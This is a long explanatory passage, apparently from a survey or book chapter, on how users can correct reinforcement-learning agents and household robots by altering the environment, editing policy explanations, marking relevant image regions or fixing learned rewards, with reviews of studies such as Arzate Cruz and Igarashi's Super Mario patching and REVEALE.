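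A larger problem for most end users is that the actor computes a new policy after every change. Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022) make the same assumption in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, where they search for altered environments in which an agent does what an observer expected. In their example, a taxi makes a detour before collecting its passenger. The software first lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it, but the taxi still makes the detour. The software then removes the need for fuel and retrains it again, and the taxi goes straight to the passenger, so the detour must have been for fuel.

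This is good evidence about the reason for the behaviour. It also suggests that a user, who can't remove the taxi's need for fuel, could fill the tank before the taxi sets off. That might not work, because the taxi would still be running the policy it learned before she filled it.

### Blocking off the stairs

Alabdulkarim and colleagues suggest that the owner of the stairs robot could block off the stairs, although they did not test this. If the barrier removed the penalty and the robot recalculated its values, the value of going up would rise from 7.1 to 8.1, above the 7.29 for going down, and the robot would stop taking the detour.

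A household robot with a fixed policy responds to the barrier without recalculating anything. Its response depends on how the barrier changes the policy's input and what the policy learned to do with similar inputs.

| What the policy responds to | What the barrier does | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| The sight of the stairs | Hides them, so the hallway looks like others from training | Up |
| The robot's position in the house | Nothing, since the input stays the same | Down, as before |
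| Anything that looks like an obstacle | Adds an obstacle near the short route | Down, for a new reason |
| The whole image, which never included a barrier in training | Makes the input unfamiliar | Hard to predict |

The detour ends reliably only in the first case. An explanation that mentions the stairs fits all four cases, because it identifies the source of the penalty but not which part of the input the policy uses to avoid it.

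Retraining might not help either, because the robot was penalised for being close to the stairs, not for falling down them. If the reward software measures the distance to the stairs, the robot will lose a point for passing them even with a barrier in front. Going up would still be worth 7.1, and the robot would still go down after another month of training in the same house. The developer would have to change the reward to account for the barrier.

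Experiments with simpler agents give some reason for caution. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent trained with Dyna-Q, a version of Q-learning that adds practice in a learned model of the environment. When the researchers added obstacles to its grid, the agent followed its old path and hit one. In another grid, it hit a closed gate. A simple safety system that replaced dangerous actions with stopping prevented the collision with the obstacle, but the agent got stuck. After retraining with the gate closed, the agent found a route to the goal.

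Removing a danger can disrupt an agent's behaviour as much as adding an obstacle, as happened to the Kangaroo agents when Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and coconuts. Those agents had trained on one unchanging game, and a robot trained in hundreds of differently furnished houses would probably cope much better with a barrier. Still, the owner of the stairs robot would be wise to try the barrier first with an empty cup and stay nearby.

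### When the wrong objective is still there

If the barrier works, nothing is left to correct. Avoiding open stairs is sensible for a robot, and the owner only wanted a quick delivery. The barrier lets her have one without making the robot less careful anywhere else.

The sheet over the rug, by contrast, only makes the box robot's behaviour harmless in one room. The robot still has no reason to keep rugs clean, so if the owner buys a second rug, it will push boxes over that one too. Similarly, if the parcel robot's family moved the child's nap to a back bedroom, the short route would be better for the user too, and she would have no cause to complain about the deliveries. But if the child fell asleep on the sofa by another of the robot's routes, it would drive past her, because its reward still omits the child.

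CoinRun is an even clearer case, because putting the coin back where it was in training would "repair" the agents but leave them with the wrong goal. Like returning a missing object to the coffee agents' kitchen, this restores the conditions under which the agents' habits happen to produce the right result.

So it matters whether the thing the user changes is the reason for the unwanted behaviour or only the place where she noticed it. The stairs gave the robot a reason to go the long way, but the rug gave the box robot no reason for what it did. The user can check this by imagining the agent somewhere the change hasn't been made. If she would be content with what it does there, given the conditions in that place, she has solved the problem. Otherwise, she has corrected the behaviour only in the room she changed.

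Saisubramanian and colleagues call a change robust if the side effects stay tolerable under every policy the actor could follow within its slack. A sheet over the whole rug meets this standard because the robot then can't dirty the rug on any route across the room. Covering only the three squares on the robot's present path would cost 0.6 instead of 2, but would stop protecting the rug if the robot took a different path. If the robot only ever pushes boxes across that room, the full sheet is a good remedy and is cheaper than hiring someone to retrain the robot.

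The method is limited to agents that repeat the same task, since a permanent change to the environment can interfere with later tasks or cause new side effects. It can also obstruct other agents in the same environment. A barrier that suits the tea robot might stop a cleaning robot from reaching the stairs, and someone carrying laundry might trip over it.

If the behaviour could do serious harm elsewhere, the user should treat the change as temporary and report the problem to the developer, preferably with a recording made before the change. Once the child naps in the back bedroom, the robot will deliver parcels by the best route, so new recordings won't show the problem.

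## Correcting the policy through an editable explanation

Some robots accept feedback, so the user can correct the policy itself, and the robot keeps the correction wherever it goes. The risk is that the robot applies the correction too widely. For the parcel robot with a sensor that detects the sleeping child, always taking the short route was worth 3 to the user on average, and going the long way only during naps was worth 3.6. Suppose the robot always takes the short route until, one afternoon, the user stops it and sends it the long way round. The average rises to 3.6 if the robot learns to do this whenever the child is asleep, but falls to 2 if it learns to do this every day, in which case she would have done better not to correct it.

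She made the same correction in both cases. If she had added "because the child is asleep", the robot could have inferred which other afternoons she meant.

### One objection, two rules

*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a correction's reach as the situations to which it should apply. In the paper's example, a robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and someone objects, "Not there." She may want drinks kept away from the laptop or away from the edge. If the laptop is then moved to the middle of the table, the original spot is acceptable under the first rule but not the second.

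Their system has to infer the rule from yes/no verdicts. One part of it keeps about 1,800 candidate rules, each with a weight. After every verdict, it multiplies a rule's weight by 0.95 if the rule fits and by 0.05 if it doesn't, then rescales the weights. Both drink rules fit "Not there", so the objection doesn't separate them. Suppose the robot uses the same spot again after the laptop has moved, and this time nobody objects. The laptop rule fits this verdict and the edge rule doesn't, so if the two had equal weights before, the laptop rule is now 19 times as likely. If the person had said "Too close to the laptop" the first time, the robot wouldn't have had to risk a second mistake to find this out.

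The full system combines these rules with a memory of similar situations and a learner for requirements that none of the rules can express. In simulations, with simulated people giving the verdicts, it did better than memory alone. It also asked fewer questions than language-model agents with a persistent memory, although some of those agents made fewer mistakes and coped better when the requirements changed.

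Many systems don't represent which situations a correction should apply to. In the user study in *MILE* (2025), people took control of a real robot whenever they liked, and the researchers used five of these runs to fine-tune its policy. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness as adequate. Corrections like these, with no stated scope or reason, may be enough for a robot that repeats one task in one place. Elsewhere, a correction's effect depends on which situations the neural network treats as similar, which the user can't see. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) proposes using when a person steps in as a clue to what they want, though timing is less informative than a stated reason.

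People sometimes find it hard to give reasons, though. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), users of conversational agents commented almost entirely on specific outputs, and some struggled to explain what was wrong with a response. Editing an existing explanation may be easier.

### Repairing a bug in Super Mario

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes a system in which users correct an agent by editing its explanation. The agent plays a clone of the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, in which Mario must reach the end of a level alive. The agent receives a short list of features: the contents of each of nine grid squares, the horizontal and vertical distance to the nearest enemy, whether there is a cliff nearby, and a few facts about Mario, such as whether he can jump.

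A user who notices something odd pauses the game and goes back to the moment when it began. She can then ask why the agent acted as it did, or why it didn't take another action. The software fills in a template with four kinds of information:

1. Relevant features. The software looks at states where the agent takes the same action and whose value is within 5% of the present state's. It lists the two features that occur most often in them.
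2. Danger. The agent has learned how likely its actions are to lead to states with a negative reward. The software puts this into words, using "certain" for a probability above 0.9 and "probable" for one between 0.55 and 0.75, for example.
3. Short-term goal. The software simulates the next two seconds and names the part of the reward that contributes most.
4. Contrasting outcomes. The software compares the agent's action with the one the user asked about or, for a plain "why" question, with the second-best action. If the user suggested an action, it also looks for a feature value that would have made the agent choose it.

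The relevant features are probably the least reliable part. Most squares in the game may well contain air, so "this square is air" could come up often without affecting the agent's choice. Searching for a feature value that changes the action gives better evidence because it tests the choice directly.

In the first bug that users had to fix, Mario runs into enemies when there are coins above him. A user asks why he didn't jump to the right. According to the answer, jumping would not bring Mario closer to the end of the level and would be worse in the long run, but the agent would jump if there were a pipe in square 6, at the right end of the grid's middle row. The table shows the rest of the explanation and how the user edited it.

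| Part | Agent's explanation | User's version |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Square 6 is air, and the enemy is far ahead | The enemy is far ahead and at a certain height relative to Mario |
| Danger | Running right is certain to be safe | Jumping right is certain to be safe |
| Action | Run right | Jump right |
| Goal | Make progress through the level | Kill an enemy |

The explanation gives a useful clue, since running at an enemy is clearly unsafe. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi think an error in the agent's model of the effects of its actions caused this bug.

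The user makes her changes with drop-down menus and submits them. The software then trains a policy patch, a small policy for the situation she has described:

1. It creates a practice environment that matches her features.
2. It makes her goal the only source of reward.
3. The agent explores, starting with the action she suggested.
4. Exploration ends once the agent has achieved the goal three times or has failed too often.
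5. The software calculates a new policy from this experience and copies it into every state that matches her features.

During exploration, the agent chooses its action according to the rule

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{fix}} & \text{during the first few steps}\\ \text{a random action} & \text{afterwards, with probability } \psi\\ \pi(s) & \text{afterwards, with probability } 1-\psi\end{cases}$$

where a_fix is the user's suggested action and π is the agent's existing policy. The probability ψ starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.05 with each failure. After six failures it is 0.5, so half of the later actions are random. The agent therefore relies mostly on what it already knows, and experiments more if that doesn't work.

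A patch takes between 5 and 30 seconds to train. After the repair, Mario jumps, and the user can ask why he didn't run right. The explanation is that running right would make him more likely to die, but he would do it if there were no enemy. This also gives her a first idea of where the patch stops applying.

The patch applies whenever the two features in her description match, whatever else is in the scene. Each feature can take seven values, so the description matches one in 49 of the possible combinations. It doesn't include the coins, so Mario will also jump at such an enemy when there are no coins, which is probably what she wants. But it doesn't include the cliff either, so he may also jump when there is a cliff nearby. The practice environment might not have included a cliff, and all the examples in the paper use only two features, which leaves little room to specify exceptions.

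The user can also change the entry for danger, but the patching algorithm takes only the features, the action and the goal as inputs. So stating that a jump is safe doesn't seem to affect the patch.

### What the participants managed to fix

Thirteen people who were not experts in reinforcement learning tried the system. The researchers gave them an agent trained on the game's original first level, along with a new level designed to make the agent fail in three places. They also encouraged the participants to change Mario's style of play to suit their taste.

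Twelve of the 13 participants (92.3%) got Mario through the level, and eight (61.5%) made every change they wanted. Fixing the three bugs took an average of 24.7 minutes. Participants often tried several fixes and watched Mario play again after each one. Rewatching is sensible because users tend to assume that their feedback helps (*Assessing Policy Updates*, 2025).

The changes of style are closer to misaligned behaviour than the bugs are. A bug kills Mario or leaves him jumping in circles, which anyone can see is a failure. But Mario could finish the level while ignoring enemies behind him, and only a player who wanted them dead would object. One user fixed this with a patch that made him jump straight up to kill an enemy behind him. Some of the changes that users could not make involved features missing from the system's list, or goals beyond its short time scale. Likewise, the owner of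 a parcel robot could use "the child is asleep" in a correction only if it were on the robot's list of features.

For comparison, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi tried to fix the bugs in the traditional way, by adjusting the reward and training eight new agents. Each took three to seven hours to train. Two fixed none of the bugs, and the other six fixed all but the one with the coins. The times aren't quite comparable, because a new agent has to learn the whole game, but a user could hardly wait several hours to see the effect of each correction.

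The study doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because it had no control group that made corrections without them. The menus alone might have been enough, since they already prompt the user for a situation, an action and a goal. Eight of the 13 participants also had a computer science background, and all of them had played the game before, so they knew what good play looks like.

Nine participants preferred to ask only "why didn't" questions. When asked which part of the contrasting outcomes was most useful, the largest group (38.9%) chose the change that would have made the agent take their suggested action. For the explanation as a whole, 57% preferred the parts about the action and the goal, while 43% also mentioned the features. The features determine where else a correction applies, so many users may not have given this much thought.

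### Looking at a policy and editing it

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) compared people who could edit an agent's policy with people who could only look at it. The 50 participants played Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent cook soup together. For most groups, the agent's policy was a small decision tree. A person can easily see which states an edit to a tree affects, because changing the action at the end of a branch changes it in every state that meets the conditions along that branch.

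Each participant played four rounds in each of two kitchens. One group could edit the tree between rounds, another could only look at it, and a third played with the same agent without seeing the tree. In the larger kitchen, where players could choose whether to work together, people who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than those who could only look at it. Those who could only look did no better than those who never saw it. In the smaller kitchen, where players had to pass each other ingredients, editing did not help significantly.

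A further group played with a neural network they could not inspect. It scored significantly higher than all the trees in the smaller kitchen. In the larger one, it also scored higher than the edited trees, but not significantly. The network was already stronger in the larger kitchen, where it had averaged 295 points with a simulated partner, compared with 171 for the tree. Still, someone who only wants a higher score might be better off with a stronger agent than with one they can correct.

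People who were familiar with decision trees improved more, and opinions of the editor ranged from good to poor. The study measured the team's score, so it does not show whether people could use the editor to get behaviour they personally preferred.

### Marking what matters in the picture

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's method needs a list of features with names. If the agent sees only an image, the user can point instead. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method called EXPAND, in which a trainer rates the agent's actions and marks what matters:

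1. Every few games, the software replays a recent one to the trainer.
2. The trainer rates actions as good or bad and draws boxes around the relevant parts of the image. An object detector can suggest boxes, so the trainer may only have to remove the wrong ones.
3. The software makes five copies of each rated image, blurring everything outside the boxes by different amounts.
4. The agent learns from the ratings, applied to both the original and the blurred images, and from the game's own rewards.

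A good rating means that the action should have the highest Q-value, and a bad rating means that its Q-value should be at least 0.05 below that of the best alternative. For example, if the owner of the stairs robot rates "down" as bad when "down" has a value of 7.29 and "up" has a value of 7.1, the value of "down" should be at most 7.05. Training tries to reduce the error, which is the difference of 0.24 between 7.29 and 7.05.

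The boxes extend the rating to other images. Training also reduces the quantity

$$L_I=\frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\big|Q(s,a)-Q(f_i(s),a)\big|$$

where f_i(s) is one of the g blurred copies and A is the set of actions. It is 0 if blurring the background makes no difference to the agent's values. The trainer's rating then applies to every scene that differs only in the parts she left unmarked.

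Guan and colleagues tested this on a simple taxi game and four Atari games, using software in place of a human trainer. In the taxi game and Pong, the agents learned to play almost perfectly with about 35% less experience and feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the boxes did not improve on ratings alone. The benefit depended on where the boxes were, since blurring or cropping images without regard to the marked regions did not help and sometimes made the agents worse.

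Three graduate students then trained agents to play Enduro, a driving game, for up to 30 minutes per agent. They gave an average of 2,026 ratings with boxes and 2,405 without, so marking the images took little extra time. The agents trained with boxes did significantly better. This is encouraging, but three trainers and three runs of each method are weak evidence about what most people could do.

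The results are also about how quickly agents learn to score points. A trainer who wanted to correct a hidden flaw would have to know what to leave unmarked. In Pong, the simulated trainer marked the ball and both paddles, so an agent could have fully complied with its feedback while still following the opponent's paddle. Leaving that paddle unmarked would have discouraged the shortcut. Failing to mark something important is more dangerous, because EXPAND treats everything outside the boxes as irrelevant. If the owner of the parcel robot marks the parcel and the door but forgets the child's bed, she trains the robot to ignore the bed.

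*AutoFocus-IL* (2025) uses a vision-language model to highlight image regions so that people don't have to. Such a model could probably pick out the lanes and cars in Enduro, but it would miss a personal preference, such as one owner's hatred of having a robot come up behind her chair.

A trainer can also set a limit by giving a contrasting case. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021) extends TAMER, a method that learns from people's ratings alone. After a bad rating, the trainer can add that another action would be better in this state, or that the same action would be good in a different state ("Going this way would be fine if the child were awake"). Both additions sped up learning in simple tasks, especially early on, but the trainer was again simulated.

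### Asking which differences matter

EXPAND leaves the trainer to work out what is relevant. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, developed a method that suggests a feature and asks the user about it. Their example is a household robot that learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs in the factory and crashes when its owner asks for her glass one. The method has four steps:

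1. The user sees the failure and demonstrates what the robot should have done.
2. The software edits features of the scene, such as an object's colour or material, and runs the robot's policy on each edited version. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the robot act as the user did.
3. The user watches the robot succeed in the edited scene, for instance with a ceramic mug, and decides whether the edited feature should matter.
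4. If it shouldn't, the software makes copies of her demonstration with other versions of that feature and fine-tunes the policy on them.

In the second step, the software solves

$$\min_{\Delta\phi}\ \text{(number of features changed)}\quad\text{such that}\quad \lvert a_t^{\text{cf}}-a_t^{\text{h}}\rvert<\varepsilon\ \text{ at every step } t$$

where Δφ is the edit, a^cf is the robot's action in the edited scene, a^h is the user's action and ε is a small tolerance. Unlike a reverse world model, this method tests the policy on every scene that it considers.

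The user's answer determines how widely her demonstration applies. If colour doesn't matter and there are 81 possible colours, one demonstration can replace 81. But a user who asked for a mug and thinks of the glass object as a cup would say that material matters. The software can't determine this in advance because it depends on what she meant by the request.

A small pilot study shows why people might need the suggestion. Peng and colleagues asked five people to specify which features of a robot's task were relevant, without showing them any counterfactuals. None did better than chance. Two listed too many features, such as the colours of the flower and the pan when the task was to put the flower on the pan. Their corrections would have been too narrow, since they might not apply to a flower of another colour. The other three listed too few, which would have made their corrections too broad.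 When the task was to put an object on the blue pan, they selected only the colour, because they didn't consider that the robot might later face a blue object that wasn't a pan.

In the main study, 20 people each judged 12 failures in three simulated environments. They first saw the failed behaviour and said which feature had caused it and whether that feature should matter. They then saw a counterfactual demonstration and answered again. Their answers about the cause were significantly more accurate the second time in all three environments (p < 0.001). The improvement was largest in the most complicated environment, where objects came in 29 shapes and 81 colours. Everyone saw the counterfactuals second, so some of the improvement may have come from considering each failure twice.

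Participants also had to recognise when the robot should *not* ignore a suggested feature. When the task did depend on the feature, as going to the blue object depends on colour, they recognised this 79% of the time. In the other cases, about one in five, a user could have approved a harmful correction. The researchers had also told participants what each task required, and people may find it harder to judge preferences they have never put into words.

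No participant corrected a robot from start to finish. Software provided the demonstrations, and the researchers simulated the fine-tuning using the participants' rates of correct answers. More accurate answers led to better policies. The robots had learned by imitating demonstrations rather than through reinforcement learning, but the search for a counterfactual works the same way for any policy the software can run.

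The method needs a list of features that might matter and software that can edit them in an image. Users also have limited choices: they can accept one colour or all colours, but they can't accept blue and green while excluding red. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a more direct test of explanations. People demonstrated corrections to a real robot arm after receiving an explanation, after watching the robot, or with no guidance. However, their corrections changed a learned reward rather than the policy directly.

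### Corrections that collide

Two corrections can apply to the same state, even if each covers a sensible range of states. Suppose the parcel robot's owner makes one patch that sends it the long way when the child is asleep, and later another that sends it the short way when the parcel is heavy. If a heavy parcel arrives during a nap, both patches apply. In Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's system, a patch replaces the policy's existing choices in every state it matches, so the newer patch would presumably override the older one and the robot would pass the child. They acknowledge that patches with contradictory goals can create unwanted behaviour, and suggest letting users choose whether a patch applies everywhere or only in one place.

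Guaranteeing that each patch stays within its limits does not resolve this conflict. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes a repair that changes a controller's output only in selected regions and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. Even if software made both of the owner's patches this precise, they would still conflict over the heavy parcel. However, the software could compare the two descriptions when she submits the second patch and ask her which should take priority.

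Conflicts are more likely when several people share a robot. The woman who hates having the tea robot come up behind her chair could correct it, but her husband might prefer the old route. If the robot can tell them apart, "when I am in the chair" would be a better description than "when someone is in the chair", and a correction without a description would include neither condition.

It can also be hard to remove one person's corrections later. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) studies a robot whose single neural network is trained on corrections from three simulated users, who take turns. Retraining it without one user's data doesn't recreate the robot that would have existed without her, because the other two would have seen different behaviour and corrected different things. Separate patches would be easier to delete but would have the same problem. If a wife's patch changed the robot's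 route and her husband then made a patch to stop it bumping into a table on the new route, his patch would remain after she deleted hers and might affect the robot somewhere he never intended.

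## Correcting the reward the agent has learned

A policy patch changes what an agent does in the situations its user has described, but correcting the reward can also improve the agent's behaviour in situations nobody thought to describe, because it changes what the agent is trying to achieve. If the parcel robot learned that passing a sleeping child lowers its user's reward by 5, it would have a reason to avoid her on the sofa as well as in her bedroom. It would first have to work out a new policy from the corrected reward, because the old policy would still take the short route.

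People rarely write down everything they want, so some agents estimate the user's reward from what people do. This estimate, called the learned reward, can fit everything the agent has seen and still be wrong about something it hasn't seen.

### From behaviour back to a reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour, usually a person's demonstrations, and looks for a reward that would explain it. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features:

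$$R(\tau)=\sum_{i}\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)$$

Here τ is a trajectory (the sequence of states in all or part of a run), φ_i(τ) is the amount of feature i in it, and θ_i is that feature's weight. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a robot learns to carry a cup of coffee across a table. Two of the features are how upright the cup is and how far the arm stays from a laptop. If the weights were 3 and 2, a path that scored 0.9 for uprightness and 0.5 for distance would have a reward of 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.7.

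Nobody demonstrates a task perfectly, so reward-learning methods usually assume only that people are more likely to choose better trajectories. The probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to exp(βR(τ)), where R(τ) is its reward and β measures how consistently the person acts on her preferences. With a β of 1, a trajectory whose reward is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The software searches for the reward weights that make the demonstrations most probable.

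More than one set of weights can fit. Suppose the robot's teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything, and her distance from the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. She may not care about the laptop. Or she may care, but have found it too hard to control everything at once. To represent this, the researchers give each feature its own β, which they interpret as the person's attention to it:

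$$P(\tau\mid\theta,\beta)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Attention and weight affect the data only through their product. The table uses invented numbers to compare two paths that differ only in that one is a unit farther from the laptop.

| Teacher | Attention β | Weight θ | Product | Likelihood of the farther path relative to the nearer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
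| Attentive, doesn't care | 1 | 0 | 0 | The same |
| Cares a lot, not attending | 0 | 5 | 0 | The same |
| Attentive, cares a little | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 times |
| Cares a lot, distracted | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 2.7 times |

Demonstrations of this kind could not distinguish the first teacher from the second, or the third from the fourth, no matter how many were given. Standard methods assume the same β for every feature, so they would treat the second teacher like the first. The robot would then keep the cup upright but pass uncomfortably close to her laptop.

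### Checking the reward through its explanation

Features that always occur together cause a similar problem. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), describe a self-driving car that learns from data in which drivers always stop for a person walking dogs. At least four rewards fit:

- one that ignores dogs,
- one for stopping for pedestrians who have dogs with them,
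- one for stopping for pedestrians or dogs,
- one for stopping for any object, including leaves and plastic bags.

The third is the intended one. If the car learns the second, it may not stop for a dog that is alone, but nobody will discover this from data that contain no such dog.

Their method, REVEALE, lets a tester examine the reward before the car drives anywhere. It starts from pairs of trajectories that someone has ranked. If R is the true reward, the probability that the first trajectory of a pair ranks higher is

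$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2\mid R)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)}+e^{\beta R(\tau_2)}}$$

so with a β of 1 and a difference in reward of 1, it is 73%. The method then works in rounds:

1. The software finds the reward that is most probable given the rankings.
2. The tester chooses states from the training data and asks for an explanation of the reward in each.
3. The software gives the value of the reward there and a number for each feature showing how much it contributes.
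4. The tester accepts or rejects the explanation. If she rejects it, the software explains the same state using another plausible reward, and she picks the explanation that is closer to the right reasoning.
5. The software updates its estimate and starts again, until she has accepted an explanation for every test state.

In a follow-up paper, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give an example for the car with the second reward. In a state with a pedestrian and dogs, the combination of the two contributes 0.5, the pedestrian 0.25, the dogs 0.15 and other objects 0.1. From the low number for dogs, the tester can work out that the car might not stop for a dog without an owner. The method's main attraction is that she doesn't have to think of the lone dog in advance. But she does have to realise that 0.15 is too low, which is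 harder than noticing a car driving towards a dog.

Her choice between two explanations restricts the rewards that the software can still consider. If she prefers explanation A to explanation B, the learned reward's own explanation, X_R, has to be closer to A:

$$D(X_A,X_R)<D(X_B,X_R)$$

where D is a measure of distance. With a linear reward, the software discards every candidate that breaks this rule. If the explanations were random, each choice would halve the remaining possibilities on average, so seven choices would eliminate more than 99% of them. Real explanations aren't random, and in the experiments it took 64 choices to reach the best accuracy with linear rewards and 256 with rewards represented by a neural network. If the tester could supply the correct number for every feature herself, one explanation would be enough, because in a linear reward these numbers are the weights. But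 someone who could do that could have written the reward down in the first place.

Discarding candidate rewards outright also means that a tester who picks the wrong explanation once could eliminate the reward she wants. The researchers' analysis assumes that all the feedback is correct. For neural networks, they use a version that penalises disagreement with her choices without ruling anything out.

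They tested the method in five simulated domains whose training data were misleading or incomplete. LavaLand had no lava during training. In WaterWorld, the water was always in the same place, so the agent could learn to avoid the place instead of the water. In CoinRush, the coins and enemies always had the same colours. After training, an agent used the learned reward to compute a policy for altered versions of the domain. The table gives the average true reward it earned. The two middle columns give the results for rewards corrected by choosing between explanations. Gradients show whether each feature raises or lowers the reward, and by how much, while saliency maps show only how much.

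| Domain | Rankings of trajectories only | With gradients | With saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk (the car and the dogs) | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav (choosing a safe route) | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Gradients helped in every domain and came very close to the best possible result in four. Saliency maps made the car in DogWalk much worse than it was without explanations. They showed that dogs mattered, but not whether the car should gain or lose reward because of them. A tester can therefore answer every question correctly and still damage the reward if the explanation leaves out something essential.

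Mahmud and colleagues report that in DogWalk, the agents corrected with gradients fell only 0.01 short of the best average but still ran into risks 11% of the time. The researchers also tried adding more ranked trajectories, but this stopped helping at 128 for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks because the extra trajectories came from the same source and contained nothing new.

The researchers report no human participants. The results are averages over 60 random runs, some with hundreds of choices, so software evidently simulated the tester. The experiments are good evidence that feedback on explanations contains information that rankings of trajectories lack, but they provide no evidence that a person would give the right feedback or have the patience to compare 64 pairs of lists of numbers.

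### Asking about the feature that varied

The coffee robot also needs its teacher's help, but it can work out which question to ask. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* relies on people's tendency to keep steady whatever they are controlling. If the cup is upright in every demonstration but the distance to the laptop varies widely, it is better for the robot to ask about the laptop.

How much a feature varies means little by itself, because some features naturally vary more than others. The software therefore simulates demonstrators who attend to different combinations of features, and records how much each feature varies when they control it and when they ignore it. Suppose the teacher's variation in laptop distance is nine times as likely for a demonstrator who ignores the laptop as for one who controls its distance. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, there is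 now a 90% chance that she wasn't controlling the distance. The software calculates this for whole sets of features and picks the most probable set.

This check would miss a feature that never varied. In LavaLand, for example, the amount of lava was zero in every trajectory, whether or not anybody cared about lava, so its variance would not prompt the robot to ask.

The robot then says that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations that focus on it. These should show whether the teacher didn't care about that distance or wasn't paying attention to it. When the software learns from both sets, it uses a low β for the laptop and a high β for everything else in the first set, and the reverse in the second. A tilted cup in the new demonstrations therefore has little effect on the weight for uprightness.

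The researchers first tried this in a simulation with four features: distance from the laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and uprightness of the cup. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations in which she neglected one or two features, then up to five more about whichever features the robot asked for. The researchers judged the learned reward by taking the 20 test trajectories that scored highest on it and calculating how good they really were. Asking about the features that varied worked better than asking about random ones, whether the teacher had neglected one feature or two, though with two the size of the advantage depended on which ones she had neglected.

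When the neglected feature was height above the table, the learned reward was good from the start, probably because paths that did well on the other three features also tended to stay low. The simulated teachers behaved exactly as the learning method assumes people do, an advantage the method wouldn't have with real people.

In a harder version, the table also held an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, none of which mattered. A language model removed irrelevant features before the robot chose its question, and the method again matched or beat random questions. The model was told to keep only features that a typical person would consider necessary. This sensibly avoids questions about irrelevant objects, but it could also remove features that matter only to people with unusual preferences, and those are the preferences the robot should ask about.

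### What people did when the robot asked

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm by guiding it with their hands. Each person did this under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's own attempt, and after the robot had named the feature it was uncertain about. In each condition, they gave three demonstrations for a robot that had not learned to keep away from people and three for one that had not learned about the laptop. The researchers combined these with a fixed set of initial demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward improved, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards in the test set.

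| What came before the demonstrations | Change in reward | Workload score | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| The robot's own attempt | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| The name of the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

Only the explanation improved the reward, and it did significantly better than each of the other two versions (p < 0.001). But the improvement was small, about 2% of the range, and most of it seems to have come from how the software treated the demonstrations. The software applied the special values of β only after an explanation, because only an explanation indicated what participants were supposed to attend to. Without these values, the same demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017. When the researchers applied the values to all three versions, the differences between the versions were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183).

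So the explanation helped mainly by letting the software justifiably assume what the teacher was paying attention to. There is less evidence that it improved her demonstrations. On average, people who heard that the robot was uncertain about the laptop kept the arm hardly any farther from it than the others did.

The request also led participants to control the other features less while they concentrated on the one the robot had named. In the task about keeping away from people, the spread between participants in their distance from the laptop was 3.36 times as large as without guidance, and the spread in how upright they held the cup was 1.85 times as large. In the task about the laptop, the spread in uprightness roughly doubled. A robot that gave equal weight to every feature in these demonstrations could learn to keep away from people but not to keep the coffee cup upright. This is probably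 why the demonstrations made the reward worse when the software treated them like any others.

Participants also disagreed more about the named feature. Some thought they were being asked to show a safe working distance from the laptop and moved closer to it than before, while others stayed as far away as they could. The phrase "distance to the laptop" doesn't specify whether to move closer or farther away, or by how much. The researchers suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour to the name.

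Watching the robot's own attempt did not reliably help people find the problem, and they often emphasised the wrong feature afterwards. Still, as many people preferred watching the attempt as preferred the explanation. One said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to start from nothing.

Two important parts of the method remain untested with people. The robot always named the right feature, so the study does not show what happens when the variance points to the wrong one. The researchers also told everyone at the start that all four features mattered, so no participant was indifferent to the laptop. An indifferent teacher might feel obliged to avoid it just because the robot had asked. The researchers propose that a robot could first ask whether the feature matters and request demonstrations only if the teacher says yes.

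### Comparing two short trajectories

Many learned rewards are neural networks, which have no easy-to-read list of weights. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains a reward by showing how it scores behaviour. The user sees part of a run next to an alternative that starts in the same state, with the average reward per step for each. In the paper's example, a car averages 4 when it drives straight ahead and 2 when it swerves towards the other lane.

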